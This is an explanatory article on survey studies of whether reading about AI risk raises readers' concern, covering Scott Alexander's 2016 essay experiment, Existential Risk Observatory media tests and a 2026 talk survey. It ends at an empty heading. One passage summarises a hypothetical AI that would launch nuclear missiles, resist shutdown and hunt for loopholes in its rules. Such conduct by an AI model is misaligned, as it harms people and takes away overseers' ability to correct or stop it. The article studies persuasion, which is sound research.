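# Does reading about AI risk raise concern whatever the argument?

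## What is being compared, and how studies measure it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. People who take this possibility seriously have written essays, op-eds and books to persuade others, and since 2016 several researchers and bloggers have tested such texts on readers. They usually ask people how worried they are about AI, give them something to read, and ask again. Reported worry usually rises, often by similar amounts after very different texts.

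That pattern matters to anyone choosing what to give people to read about AI risk. Suppose a teacher has an hour of students' attention and is choosing between a long illustrated explainer and a dry academic summary. If the choice hardly matters, the teacher can use either and put the effort into finding more readers. But a bad choice wastes the hour if the text matters a lot. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much of the rise in worry comes from the particular text, which is most of the difficulty.

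### Concern, exposure and content

Concern means a person's answer to a question such as "how concerned are you about AI risk?", usually on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10. It is a different thing from an estimated probability of catastrophe, though some researchers ask for that instead. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a Harvard talk what probability they put on AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The two can come apart within one person. In the comments under Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, a blog post about an experiment with five essays, a reader who had gone through the raw data counted four respondents who gave the top score to human-level AI arriving, to its turning hostile and to its winning, and who rated their own concern at 1 or 2 out of 10. (Another commenter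 guessed that some of them assumed smart people were already on the case.)

The exposure effect is the rise in concern that comes from reading any serious text on AI risk. The content effect of a text is the difference between the rise it produces and the average rise across all serious texts. Content effects can therefore be negative, and they average zero across those texts. "Content" is used loosely here to include everything particular to a text, such as its argument, length, jokes and examples. A vivid essay may therefore raise more concern than a dull one without having a better argument.

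### What a measured change is made of

Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change in the concern of reader $i$ after reading text $j$, that is, the second answer minus the first. It is a sum:

$$\Delta_{ij} = M + E + C_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $M$ is the effect of measurement (from answering the same question twice and wanting to please whoever asks), $E$ is the exposure effect, $C_j$ is the content effect of text $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

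Marta, an invented reader, rates her concern about AI risk at 5 on a ten-point scale. She then reads an essay, text A, and rates her concern at 6, a change of 1. Suppose we could see what made up that change, though in reality nobody can.

Marta gave her 5 without much thought, but the question stayed with her, and she would have come out 0.3 higher the second time even if she had spent the interval reading about gardening. Methodologists call this a testing effect. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, the classic treatment from 1963, compare it to a trial of a weight-loss therapy in which the first weigh-in is enough to start people dieting. Marta also suspects that a person who sends her an essay on the dangers of AI hopes to see a higher number, and being polite she adds another 0.2. That is a demand effect: a change in answers that comes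 from guessing what the researcher wants, not from a change of mind. It takes two steps, as Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, define it: participants infer the purpose of the experiment, and then they answer so as to help confirm the hypothesis. So $M$ is 0.5 for Marta. (For other people it could be negative. Someone who remembers saying 5 may stick to 5 in order to look consistent.)

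The exposure effect adds 0.6 because Marta, who rarely thinks about AI risk, has just spent twenty minutes reading about it as a serious matter. Another competent essay would have added the same amount. Text A is a little better than the average essay, which adds another 0.2 and brings the total to 1.3.

The remaining −0.3 is noise, which covers everything else, such as Marta's tiredness, her dislike of the author's tone, and a scale that only takes whole numbers. Noise can be large compared with the effects researchers are looking for. AI Impacts (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, polled Americans on the probability of catastrophe before and after one short argument. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% repeated it. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions,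 plausibly because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

The sum is simplified: it gives every reader the same $M$ and $E$, treats individual differences as noise, and assumes that the terms do not affect one another. The last assumption is not quite right. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six political science experiments on 13,163 American adults, in which asking people beforehand shrank the measured effects by about a fifth on average. The sum is still good enough to show what each kind of study can and cannot measure.

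### What each comparison isolates

Researchers can't separate the parts of Marta's change by looking at her alone. But they can average over many readers, which cancels most of the noise, and then subtract one group's average from another's, which cancels whatever the two groups have in common.

The subtraction only works if the groups were alike before they read anything. With random assignment, chance decides who reads which text, so the groups start out differing only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger. Without it, a text that already worried people tend to choose could seem to raise concern more or less than it does.

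We can see what each subtraction leaves by treating Marta's numbers as the averages for a large group and adding three more texts. The first, Text B, is another serious essay on AI risk, a bit worse than average, with a content effect of −0.2. The second is an unrelated essay. The third is a neutral article about AI, which raises concern by 0.2 merely by bringing AI to mind.

| Comparison | What is left | With the invented numbers |
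|---|---|---|
| The same readers before and after text A | $M + E + C_A$ | 1.3 |
| Text A against an unrelated essay | $E + C_A$, plus any wish to please that only text A arouses | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Text A against a neutral text about AI | $C_A$ and the part of $E$ that goes beyond thinking about AI at all, plus any extra wish to please | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Text A against text B | $C_A - C_B$ | 0.4 |

A before-and-after study with no control text for a comparison group to read yields only the 1.3. A measurement effect of 1.3 with no exposure effect would produce that figure, and so would the reverse. Recruiting ten thousand more readers would not help, because a larger sample reduces noise but does not separate the two effects. Kestin and Soares's study has this problem. Its 89 matched respondents went from an average of 50.5% to 56.9%, a rise of about 6 percentage points. They acknowledge that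 people who have just listened to a talk about extinction may feel social pressure to give a higher number. Because no second audience listened to a different talk, their data cannot show how much of the rise that pressure explains.

Campbell and Stanley present this design as a "bad example", and two more of their reasons apply here. First, other events can change people's attitudes between the two questions. In a 1940 study, France fell while American students were reading Nazi propaganda, and the change in their attitudes was probably due more to the news than to the reading. This hardly matters for a study done in one sitting, but it does for a follow-up a month later. Second, scores regress to the mean. Extreme answers are partly due to chance, so people selected for their low first answers will on average give higher second ones even if the text has no effect. In Campbell and Stanley's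 illustration, the average score is 10 and first and second scores correlate at 0.5, so people who scored 7 the first time average 8.5 the second time. When a researcher reports that the least worried readers moved the most, some of that movement may therefore be regression to the mean.

Comparison with a group that reads an unrelated essay removes most of these influences. That group also answers twice and lives through the same news, so neither affects the difference between the groups. The comparison only partly removes the wish to please, because readers of an unrelated essay have less of a hint about which answer would be welcome. That is why the table gives a range.

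Researchers can also avoid the testing effect by questioning participants only after they read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants were randomly assigned to see headlines about existential risk, present-day harms or benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. Random assignment should have made the groups similar at the start, so a difference at the end is evidence of an effect. In the first experiment, people who saw the existential-risk headlines rated AI's capability of causing such catastrophes 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did.

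A control group that sees nothing provides a different comparison from one that reads an essay about gardening. Campbell and Stanley point out that a study always compares the treatment group with whatever the control group was doing in the meantime. There is no settled practice about what that should be. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published work and found that researchers used placebo texts inconsistently. They advise averaging over many placebo texts instead of relying on one.

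Comparing a warning with a neutral text about AI is a stricter test, because both groups have been thinking about AI and any remaining difference comes from the warning. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) had the groups needed for this comparison. It randomly assigned 815 people to read either one of four neutral packets of articles or a "Doomsday" packet on catastrophic risks. The Doomsday readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively afterward. But Hou and colleagues were mainly interested in wording, and they compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so that result belongs in the top row of the table.

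Only a comparison of one risk text with another measures the effect of content. Both groups answer the same questions and read something serious about AI risk, so $M$ and $E$ nearly cancel, leaving $C_A - C_B$. If text B is pushy, its readers may guess its purpose more easily, and a little of the demand effect will remain. Message testing is based on such comparisons. A campaign tries several texts on samples of readers and uses the one that performs best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 respondents, and existential risk came last. Some of the other themes, such as jobs and children, are outside AI risk in the narrow sense, so the test compared subjects as well as texts.

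Comparing two risk texts gives no information about $E$. Text A could score 0.4 higher than text B whether both raise concern a great deal or neither does much. The content effect of a single text also depends on which other texts are in the study, because researchers measure it against an average across several texts, and a different selection would give a different average.

### Telling a difference from luck

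Even with perfect random assignment, two groups reading the same essay would not show exactly the same rise in concern, because people's answers vary. The standard deviation measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. If concern has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a rise of half a point is 0.2 standard deviations. Using standard deviations lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

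By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty. Suppose changes in concern have a standard deviation of 2 points and text A beats text B by 0.4. With 100 readers for each text, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six, so the result is not significant. With 400 readers for each text, it would do so about one time in two hundred, so the same gap is significant. The texts are the same, but quadrupling the readers halves the noise in each average, because that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readers.

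"Not significant" therefore does not mean "no difference". This matters because the best-known result in this literature is that several essays did not differ significantly from one another. Hou and colleagues also point out that a p-value, the probability used to judge significance, can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. They instead use Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A Bayes factor can favour an effect, favour the absence of one, or show that there are too few data to tell.

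### Three views

Disagreements about these studies are about the sizes of $M$, $E$ and $C_j$. Some people think that $E$ accounts for nearly all of the rise in concern and that the content effects are close to zero, so any serious text raises concern about as much as the best one. Others think that content matters enough to make choosing a text carefully worthwhile. And some think that $M$ accounts for part of the rise, so the studies overstate how much people have changed their minds. Someone who believes that $M$ is large can still hold either view about content, because $M$ cancels when researchers compare one risk text with another.

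## The view that any serious text will do: the 2016 five-essay experiment

The best evidence that the choice of text hardly matters comes from an experiment that the blogger Scott Alexander ran on his readers in September and October 2016. Alexander had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk. In his recruitment post, *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he explained that plenty of such essays already existed, and he wanted to see whether any of them was better before promoting his own. He also wanted to know whether persuasive essays work at all. More than 3,000 people took part. The four essays on AI risk differed considerably in length and style, but Alexander found no significant difference in how much concern they produced.

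AI was a more speculative subject in 2016. Alexander conceded in his own essay that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test, and his main example of recent progress was AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March.

### The design

Each participant read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. That digit has nothing to do with anyone's opinion of AI, so it works much like random assignment. It also helps with a follow-up, because a participant's birth date shows which essay they were assigned even if they have forgotten. Four of the essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, the control, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

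Alexander hosted all five essays on his own site and removed anything that identified the authors, so that readers would not react to a name or a page design. This mostly worked, since 67% of readers had no idea afterward who had written their essay, 23% had a vague guess, and about 10% were fairly sure. He had told people to stop reading if they felt like it, because holding a reader's attention is part of what makes an essay persuasive. 70% said they finished, and another 22% read at least half.

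Before collecting data, Alexander chose one question as his main outcome: "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", on a scale from 1 to 10. About half of the participants answered the questions both before and after reading. The others answered only afterward, because Alexander worried that a first answer would anchor the second or show people which number they were expected to raise. He reported on Slate Star Codex that the pre-test made no real difference, and he pooled the two groups.

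### The five essays

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a popular explainer full of jokes, drawings and graphs, uses historical analogies to argue that AI may progress much faster than people expect. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) summarizes its central step, in which an AI with the intelligence of a "village idiot" improves itself until it reaches Einstein's level. The next improvement then comes more easily because the AI is smarter, and the leaps keep growing. Someone who made a shortened version and announced it on Product Hunt counted 23,532 words in the essay's two parts. Alexander listed only the title of the first part.

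Alexander's own entry was a draft of his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He writes that if AI takes decades to pass from human to superhuman intelligence, people will have time to react, but if it takes days or weeks, they will need to have prepared. He then argues that one program could be a match for humanity. People keep lions in zoos purely because people are smarter, and a superintelligence would also have the world's computers and gullible humans to work with. To show why it would do harm, he imagines a system whose only goal is to cure cancer as quickly and surely as possible. Launching every nuclear missile would meet that goal better than medical research. He ends with easy fixes, arguing that the system would resist being switched off, since that would stop it from curing cancer, and would search any list of rules for loopholes.

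Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI* was by far the most academic of the essays and, by Cantor's estimate, about a fifth as long as the others. Cantor spent much of it on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can be extremely intelligent and still pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips. He told commenters that he had wanted to avoid sounding like a crazy person. Several of them found the essay dry, and a mathematician objected to a sentence about von Neumann's theory of microeconomics.

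Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* opened with human extinction as the expected outcome, then described in detail how a superintelligence might cause it. Like Urban, Cohen used jokes and pictures. One reader found that the text filled 19 pages in a word processor. It came from a website where Cohen also answered common objections, on pages that participants did not see.

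The control text was *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* by the physicist Sean Carroll. Some participants were puzzled about what it had to do with AI risk, and others guessed at once that they were in the control group.

### How much concern rose

Average concern rose by 0.5 points from the pre-test to the post-test, when all five groups averaged between 5 and 6. The differences among the four AI risk essays were not significant, but the difference between those essays and the control was. In the previous section's terms, there was good evidence of an exposure effect and none of content effects.

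Alexander's post leaves it unclear whether the 0.5 includes the control group. He gives it as the change for people "overall", which suggests that it does, but at the end he attributes half a point to reading a long essay on AI risk. The difference is small, since if the control group made up a fifth of the sample and did not change, the other four groups rose by about 0.6 on average. Either way, the figure is a before-and-after change, so it includes any measurement effect.

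Carroll's essay, the control, may have lowered concern, which would make the AI risk essays look more effective than they were. One participant took from it a new argument that humans might be unable to simulate human-level intelligence, and suspected that this had lowered their answer about when such AI would arrive. Another wondered whether there were any good arguments for worrying if this was one of the carefully chosen persuasive essays, but then worked out what was going on. These reactions would not affect the comparison of the AI risk essays with one another, which is the one the view depends on.

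A commenter called PedroS went through the raw data and sorted the readers of each essay by whether it had persuaded them, without spelling out which answers went into the count:

| Essay | Persuaded | No change | Moved the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 63.5% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Alexander | 63.4% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| Cantor | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |
| Cohen | 64.3% | 31.4% | 4.3% |
| Carroll (control) | 50.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

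The best and worst AI risk essays are 2.4 percentage points apart, and even the worst is 11.5 points above the control. Half of the control group counts as persuaded even though they read about something else. That suggests a sizable measurement effect, and some readers suspected that participants were just being polite. But politeness toward Alexander should have been about equal across the four AI risk essays.

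The similarity is more striking given how strongly readers disliked some of the essays. One called Cantor's "absolutely terribly written", and another gave up on its second paragraph. PedroS said Urban's was the essay people had loathed most when the experiment began, and could not understand how its overall effect could be positive. Blog commenters are a small and opinionated minority, so their complaints may not reflect the average participant's view. Still, using those complaints to pick an essay would not have helped. Alexander's own essay did not come out ahead, although he was testing it on people he described as heavily selected for liking his writing.

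A commenter named Salem concluded that logical arguments were not persuading anybody. On this view, an essay raises concern by making readers think about AI risk, which any essay on the subject can do.

### The steps of the argument

Alexander also asked about the separate claims that make up the case for AI risk. If content mattered, readers should have moved most on the claims their essay stressed.

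| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| humans invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These are answers on the same ten-point scale, not probabilities. Every change except the change of zero was significant. Readers were most doubtful about human-level AI arriving this century and about a takeoff within a year. Alexander found this encouraging, because the case for worrying does not strictly need either claim.

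Alexander found little evidence that any essay did better than the others on any of these questions, which surprised him, since the authors had emphasized different things. His tentative explanation was that "a rising tide lifts all boats". For example, an essay that is mostly about strange goals and hardly mentions speed might leave a reader with a general sense that AI risk is serious, which then raises all their answers, including the one about takeoff within a year. If so, strengthening one step of the argument wouldn't do much, because readers don't update step by step. He added that the data were too noisy to be sure.

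The averages in the table do not fully fit this explanation. A general rise in concern should also have raised the answer about superintelligence within 30 years, which stayed at 7.3. That answer was already the highest of the five, but it still had room to rise. The largest increases, 0.4 points each, were for takeoff within a year and for hostility. Writers on AI risk work hard to explain both, so readers may have been following the arguments.

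The results may also be similar because the essays made similar arguments. Alexander based his FAQ loosely on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Cantor put Bostrom's name in his title. All four authors were worried about a superintelligence with goals that conflict with human survival. Alexander's FAQ mentioned other dangers, such as terrorists or enemy countries getting superintelligence first, only in passing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the presentation of this argument hardly matters than that the choice of argument hardly matters. It is also unclear whether groups of about 700 readers were large enough to reveal a useful difference between the essays.

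### A month later

On October 20, in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Alexander (2016) asked the participants to come back, promising a very brief survey with nothing to read. The form at first had no option for birth dates ending in 8, which belonged to the control group. He fixed this after a reader pointed it out.

The effect was still about two-thirds as strong as it had been right after reading, which is a lot for one essay. In round numbers, concern had risen by 0.5 points and then fallen by 0.2. By comparison, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that as little as 36% of the effect remained a month after people talked about politics with an AI system.

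It is also a problem for Salem's explanation. If an essay only brings AI risk to mind, its effect should fade once people think about other things. The follow-up questions would remind people of the subject, but they would remind the control group equally, and all four AI risk groups were still significantly above the control group. Something besides temporary attention seems to have lasted, though not necessarily the argument. A reader might just remember having decided that the subject was serious. Some participants had also kept reading. One bought Bostrom's book after the first survey and found it overwrought and not very convincing.

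Concern fell much further among Cantor's readers than in the other groups, and Alexander attributed this to noise. A commenter, Sonata Green, pointed out that at follow-up Cantor's group was further from the other AI risk groups than from the control group, and questioned how the smaller gap could be significant if the larger one was noise.

This is a good objection, because with groups of similar size a larger gap is normally stronger evidence of a difference. Alexander can reply that one of the four essays had to do worst, so singling it out after seeing the results exaggerates how unusual it is. But he reported no test that allowed for this. The drop is the experiment's best sign that content matters, and it concerns how long the effect lasts, which a study done in one sitting would miss.

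The first survey had 3,627 respondents, and 2,347 returned for the second, a loss of 35%. A reader, Danielfrank, suggested that the missing people might have found AI risk too unpleasant to think about again. Average concern would then be higher in the second survey only because the unconvinced had left, and the essays might not have persuaded anyone. Alexander replied that concern had risen within the first survey, on the same day, and had fallen slightly since.

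That reply is right about the initial rise, but it does not settle whether the two-thirds figure is accurate. People who dismissed their essay may have been less likely to return for the second survey, in which case the effect across all readers faded faster than that figure suggests. The control group corrects for this only if its members dropped out for the same reasons. Some dropout was unrelated to the essays, as with one participant who missed the second survey because they had not seen the post in time.

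### Who took part

Alexander had especially invited people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid, but only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate, and 60% considered themselves at least fairly familiar with it. Those who knew less tended to think AI risk less important (a correlation of 0.47), presumably because people study what they already think matters. So the experiment mostly measured how one more text about AI risk affects people who already know of the debate.

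The remaining 38%, about 1,000 people, had "a little familiarity" with the subject, and their concern rose by 0.8 points. Alexander judged this not very different from the average of 0.5 and concluded that their minds had changed no more than those of better-informed readers. But the average includes these people, so if both figures cover the same participants, concern among the other 62% must have risen by only about 0.3 points. The less familiar readers would then have moved more than twice as much as the others. If changes in concern had a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, chance would very rarely produce such a gap between groups of this size, even with only half of each taking the pre-test.

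This supports the view that any serious text will do. If encountering the subject is what raises concern, people who have encountered it less should respond more. The finding also suggests that the effect on the general public could be larger than half a point, although Slate Star Codex readers in 2016 who knew a little about AI risk were not typical of the public.

Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or published a fuller reanalysis of its data. Alexander mentioned a possible follow-up after a year, when he hoped people would have forgotten which essay they had read. Several participants told him they would remember.

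### Which essay to send

Alexander found no significant differences between the essays but recommended one anyway. His own was somewhat underrepresented among readers whose concern rose by 3 points or more, and Cantor's had lost its effect over the month. That left Urban's and Cohen's. Some participants wrote that Cohen's repelled them, so Alexander suggested, "at the risk overinterpreting noise", that people might as well send Urban's.

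By his own account the recommendation is weak, and in PedroS's count Urban's essay made the most readers less concerned. Someone who believes that any serious text will do should choose on other grounds, such as reading time. Cantor's essay initially persuaded nearly as many people as the other three with about a fifth of the words. Alexander thought the later drop in its effect was noise, in which case it was the best use of readers' time. If the drop was real, the essay saved time but its effect did not last.

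## Before-and-after studies of news articles, op-eds and a public talk

Most of Alexander's participants already knew the debate about AI risk, and they read long essays on a blog they followed. Other people are more likely to encounter the subject in a news story or a video. In December 2022 and April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit based in Amsterdam, tested how such items affect the public. In 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of their Harvard event. None of these studies had a control group, so the reported rises in concern include any measurement effect. But they cover a wider range of material than Alexander's study, and many of the participants were new to the subject.

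The Observatory has a stake in whether media coverage raises concern, because if it does, the Observatory's own work is probably succeeding. The Observatory aims to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate, and its director, Otto Barten, has written that it does media work to raise awareness of AI risk and that it proposes regulation.

### The public's response to news coverage

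*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first study, which Alexia Georgiadis ran for the Observatory. Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through the survey recruitment platform Prolific and divided them among ten surveys of 50 people. Each survey used a different video or article, and participants answered questions before and after watching or reading it. The three videos were a clip of Elon Musk, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN report on a warning by Stephen Hawking. The seven articles included a 500-word explainer from Vox, an opinion piece from the Washington Post, and three pieces from Dutch newspapers.

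Georgiadis used two measures. For the first, Human Extinction Events, participants answered an open question by listing three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, starting with the most probable. If they named AI only after seeing the item, or ranked it higher than before, Georgiadis counted their awareness as raised. For example, someone who wrote "nuclear war, pandemic, asteroid" before and "nuclear war, AI, pandemic" after would count. The second measure, Human Extinction Percentage, is the participant's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction in the same period.

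By the first measure, awareness rose for 40% of participants on average, with a range of 26% to 64% across items. By the second, the average estimate rose 6.8 percentage points, from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Both measures have weaknesses. People who have just watched a video about AI ending humanity will easily think of AI when listing ways humanity might end, whether or not the video convinced them. Georgiadis's second measure counted a participant's awareness as raised if their estimate went up, and as unaffected if it stayed the same or went down. Vasco Grilo objected in a comment on Otto's post that this hides decreases and ignores the size of any change. In the AI Impacts poll, three people lowered their estimate for every four who raised it, so counting only the increases would have made a nearly balanced result look like a clear success. Otto replied that the full paper also looks at changes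 in the average estimate.

An average counts movement in both directions, but the answers behind it may not mean much. In a comment on a later post, the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, someone who had worked on the surveys said they preferred the open question because many people, when asked for a probability, "would just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they did not see AI as an existential risk at all.

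Otto also reports that videos raised awareness more than articles, by an average of 4.8%, but doesn't say which measure this refers to. The difference was statistically significant, but the video format may explain little of it. There were only three videos, and commenters noticed that one of them, the CNN report, had done especially well. Three of the seven articles were in Dutch and none of the videos were, so comparing the formats also means comparing languages and probably nationalities.

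The Existential Risk Observatory ran its second study in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had set off a surge of media coverage. It tested seven new items on 50 Americans each and added a question about concern, on a scale from 0 to 10. (A companion post gives the total as 300 participants, but seven surveys of 50 make 350.)

| Item | Share with higher awareness | Estimated chance of extinction by AI (percentage points) | Concern (0–10) |
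|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, "How to stop AI going rogue" | 52% | about +8 | +1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must pause | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| Time, op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| Time, op-ed by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 |
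| Fox News, video on the White House's response | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 |

Concern rose after every item, by about 1.2 points on average. That is more than twice the half-point rise in Alexander's experiment, and more than the 0.8-point rise among his readers who were less familiar with AI risk. This fits the idea that people who have heard less about AI risk respond more. The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies were more than six years apart and used different material and slightly different scales.

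### Why some items did better than others

The most effective items raised concern about twice as much as the least effective. With 50 people per item, some of that gap may be due to chance, but the Observatory proposed three explanations based on the items themselves.

Its main explanation is trust in the outlet. For each of The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, more than 80% of participants who saw an item from the outlet had at least some trust in it. For Fox News, the figures were 55% for the article and 62% for the video, and those two items raised concern the least. It also suggests that well-known speakers helped, since the CNN, CNBC and Time items featured famous people or university professors. The third explanation is length. When the Observatory pooled its two studies, longer articles tended to raise awareness more, and so did longer videos, though only slightly.

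Seven items are far too few to separate these explanations. The only items with low trust were two from Fox News, so people may have responded less to them because they distrusted the outlet or because of anything else that set those items apart. Judging by its title, the Fox News video was mainly about how the White House was responding to concerns about AI, whereas CNN's was an argument for stopping AI experiments. People's responses to the two videos might have differed just as much if the videos had swapped channels. To test the effect of trust on its own, researchers would have to show people the same text under different logos.

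Peter Wildeford warned in comments on both studies that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If distrust did make the Fox News items less persuasive, they might be considerably more persuasive to Fox News's own audience.

The two Time op-eds allow a slightly cleaner comparison because they came from the same magazine. Yudkowsky's, which called for shutting AI development down, raised the estimated chance of extinction by 11 points, and Barten and Yampolskiy's raised it by about 4. Trust in the outlet can't explain that difference. Yet both op-eds raised concern by the same 1.3 points, so someone choosing between them would reach different conclusions depending on which question they cared about. (Barten is the Observatory's director, as his TIME author page confirms. The organization tested its own director's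 op-ed and reported that it did poorly on the probability question, which speaks well of its honesty.)

A few people can also change the average estimated probability a lot. In a group of 50, one person who goes from 10% to 90% raises the average by 1.6 points, and five such people raise it by 8, the whole increase for the Fox News video. The Existential Risk Observatory suspected a similar effect. The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, moved least for CNN, both Fox News items, and the op-ed by Barten and Yampolskiy, which suggests that a few people with large increases pulled up the averages for CNN and Fox News.

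Fame explains the results less well than trust. The Fox News article did badly even though it was about a researcher whom the headline calls the "godfather" of artificial intelligence. The first study has a similar problem. A commenter, Geoffrey Miller, suggested that the CNN report had done well because people see Hawking as a genius and do not find him politically divisive. Jakub Kraus replied that CNBC's article was mostly about Hawking too and had unremarkable effects. Kraus added that most of the CNN report is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who speaks very smoothly. If Kraus is right, the report did well because someone presented the case well, which is a content effect in the loose sense.

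Length doesn't always predict a text's effect either. The Washington Post article was about as long as one from Salon but raised awareness much less. Short texts can also do well, as Cantor's essay did at first in Alexander's experiment. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, and 52% became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

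In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, 24% of participants said beforehand that AI labs should pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 39% said so afterward. Support for the US government imposing a pause if the labs did not act quickly rose from 22% to 35%.

Support for a pause by the labs was highest afterward among viewers of the CNN and CNBC items, at 54% each, and both items argued for a pause in their titles. The Economist's item raised concern as much as CNN's did, but its viewers ended up less supportive of a pause. So two items may raise concern equally and still leave people wanting different things, which a question about concern alone would not show. People may naturally take up the proposal they have just heard. However, the post does not give each group's support beforehand, so the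 groups may have differed from the start.

### Newcomers and experts at a public talk

Kestin and Soares sorted their participants by how much they already knew, which the Observatory had not done, and found a steep gradient. The event, on March 11, 2026, centered on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments that Kestin had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

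The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, and one of them had also written the book under discussion, so neither was a neutral judge of whether the event had worked. But attendees answered anonymously on their own devices, which should have reduced the pressure to please the speaker.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven probability ranges, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. Most respondents (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

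| How much they had heard about AI risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

The drop among experts came from two of the ten, as the other eight did not change their answers. If each of the two dropped by one range in the middle of the scale, where the midpoints are 20 points apart, the group's average would fall by 4 points. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's point that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. That is possible, but the drop was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the talk had little effect on people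 who considered themselves experts.

The rest of the gradient is stronger. Regression to the mean is unlikely to have caused it, because people with little familiarity began with estimates similar to those of the other groups. In Alexander's experiment, by contrast, less familiar readers were less worried to begin with.

A more serious problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only in the second survey. People whose views have just changed may feel that they had known little, while people who heard nothing surprising may decide that they already knew a great deal. The gradient would then exist partly because people's reactions to the talk affected how they rated their earlier knowledge. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this.

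Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were in their estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among people with little familiarity. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people really changed their minds. Someone who only wanted to please the speaker would have had less reason to report more confidence. But the correlation was a modest 0.29, and a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not the argument is sound.

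If newcomers do respond most, that again supports the view that any serious text raises concern, but it is also compatible with the view that content matters, because both the subject and the argument are new to them. People who have heard the case for AI risk many times have little to learn from another version, however good, while newcomers might respond much more to a good version than to a bad one. To tell which view is right, a study would have to give newcomers different texts.

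The gradient also affects how far the Observatory's results apply today, because there are fewer newcomers now. Before seeing any item, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, and 12.3% did in April 2023. The Observatory calls this "a growth of 178 percent", but the second figure is 178% of the first, so the growth is 78%. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports further rises, to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in its latest survey in 2026. The Observatory cautions that the measure is rough and that some participants do not take the questions seriously.

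If people who already know about AI risk respond less, the same articles would probably raise concern less now than they did in 2023. But concern could still rise a lot. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed it among their two most important issues.

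### Op-eds with a control group

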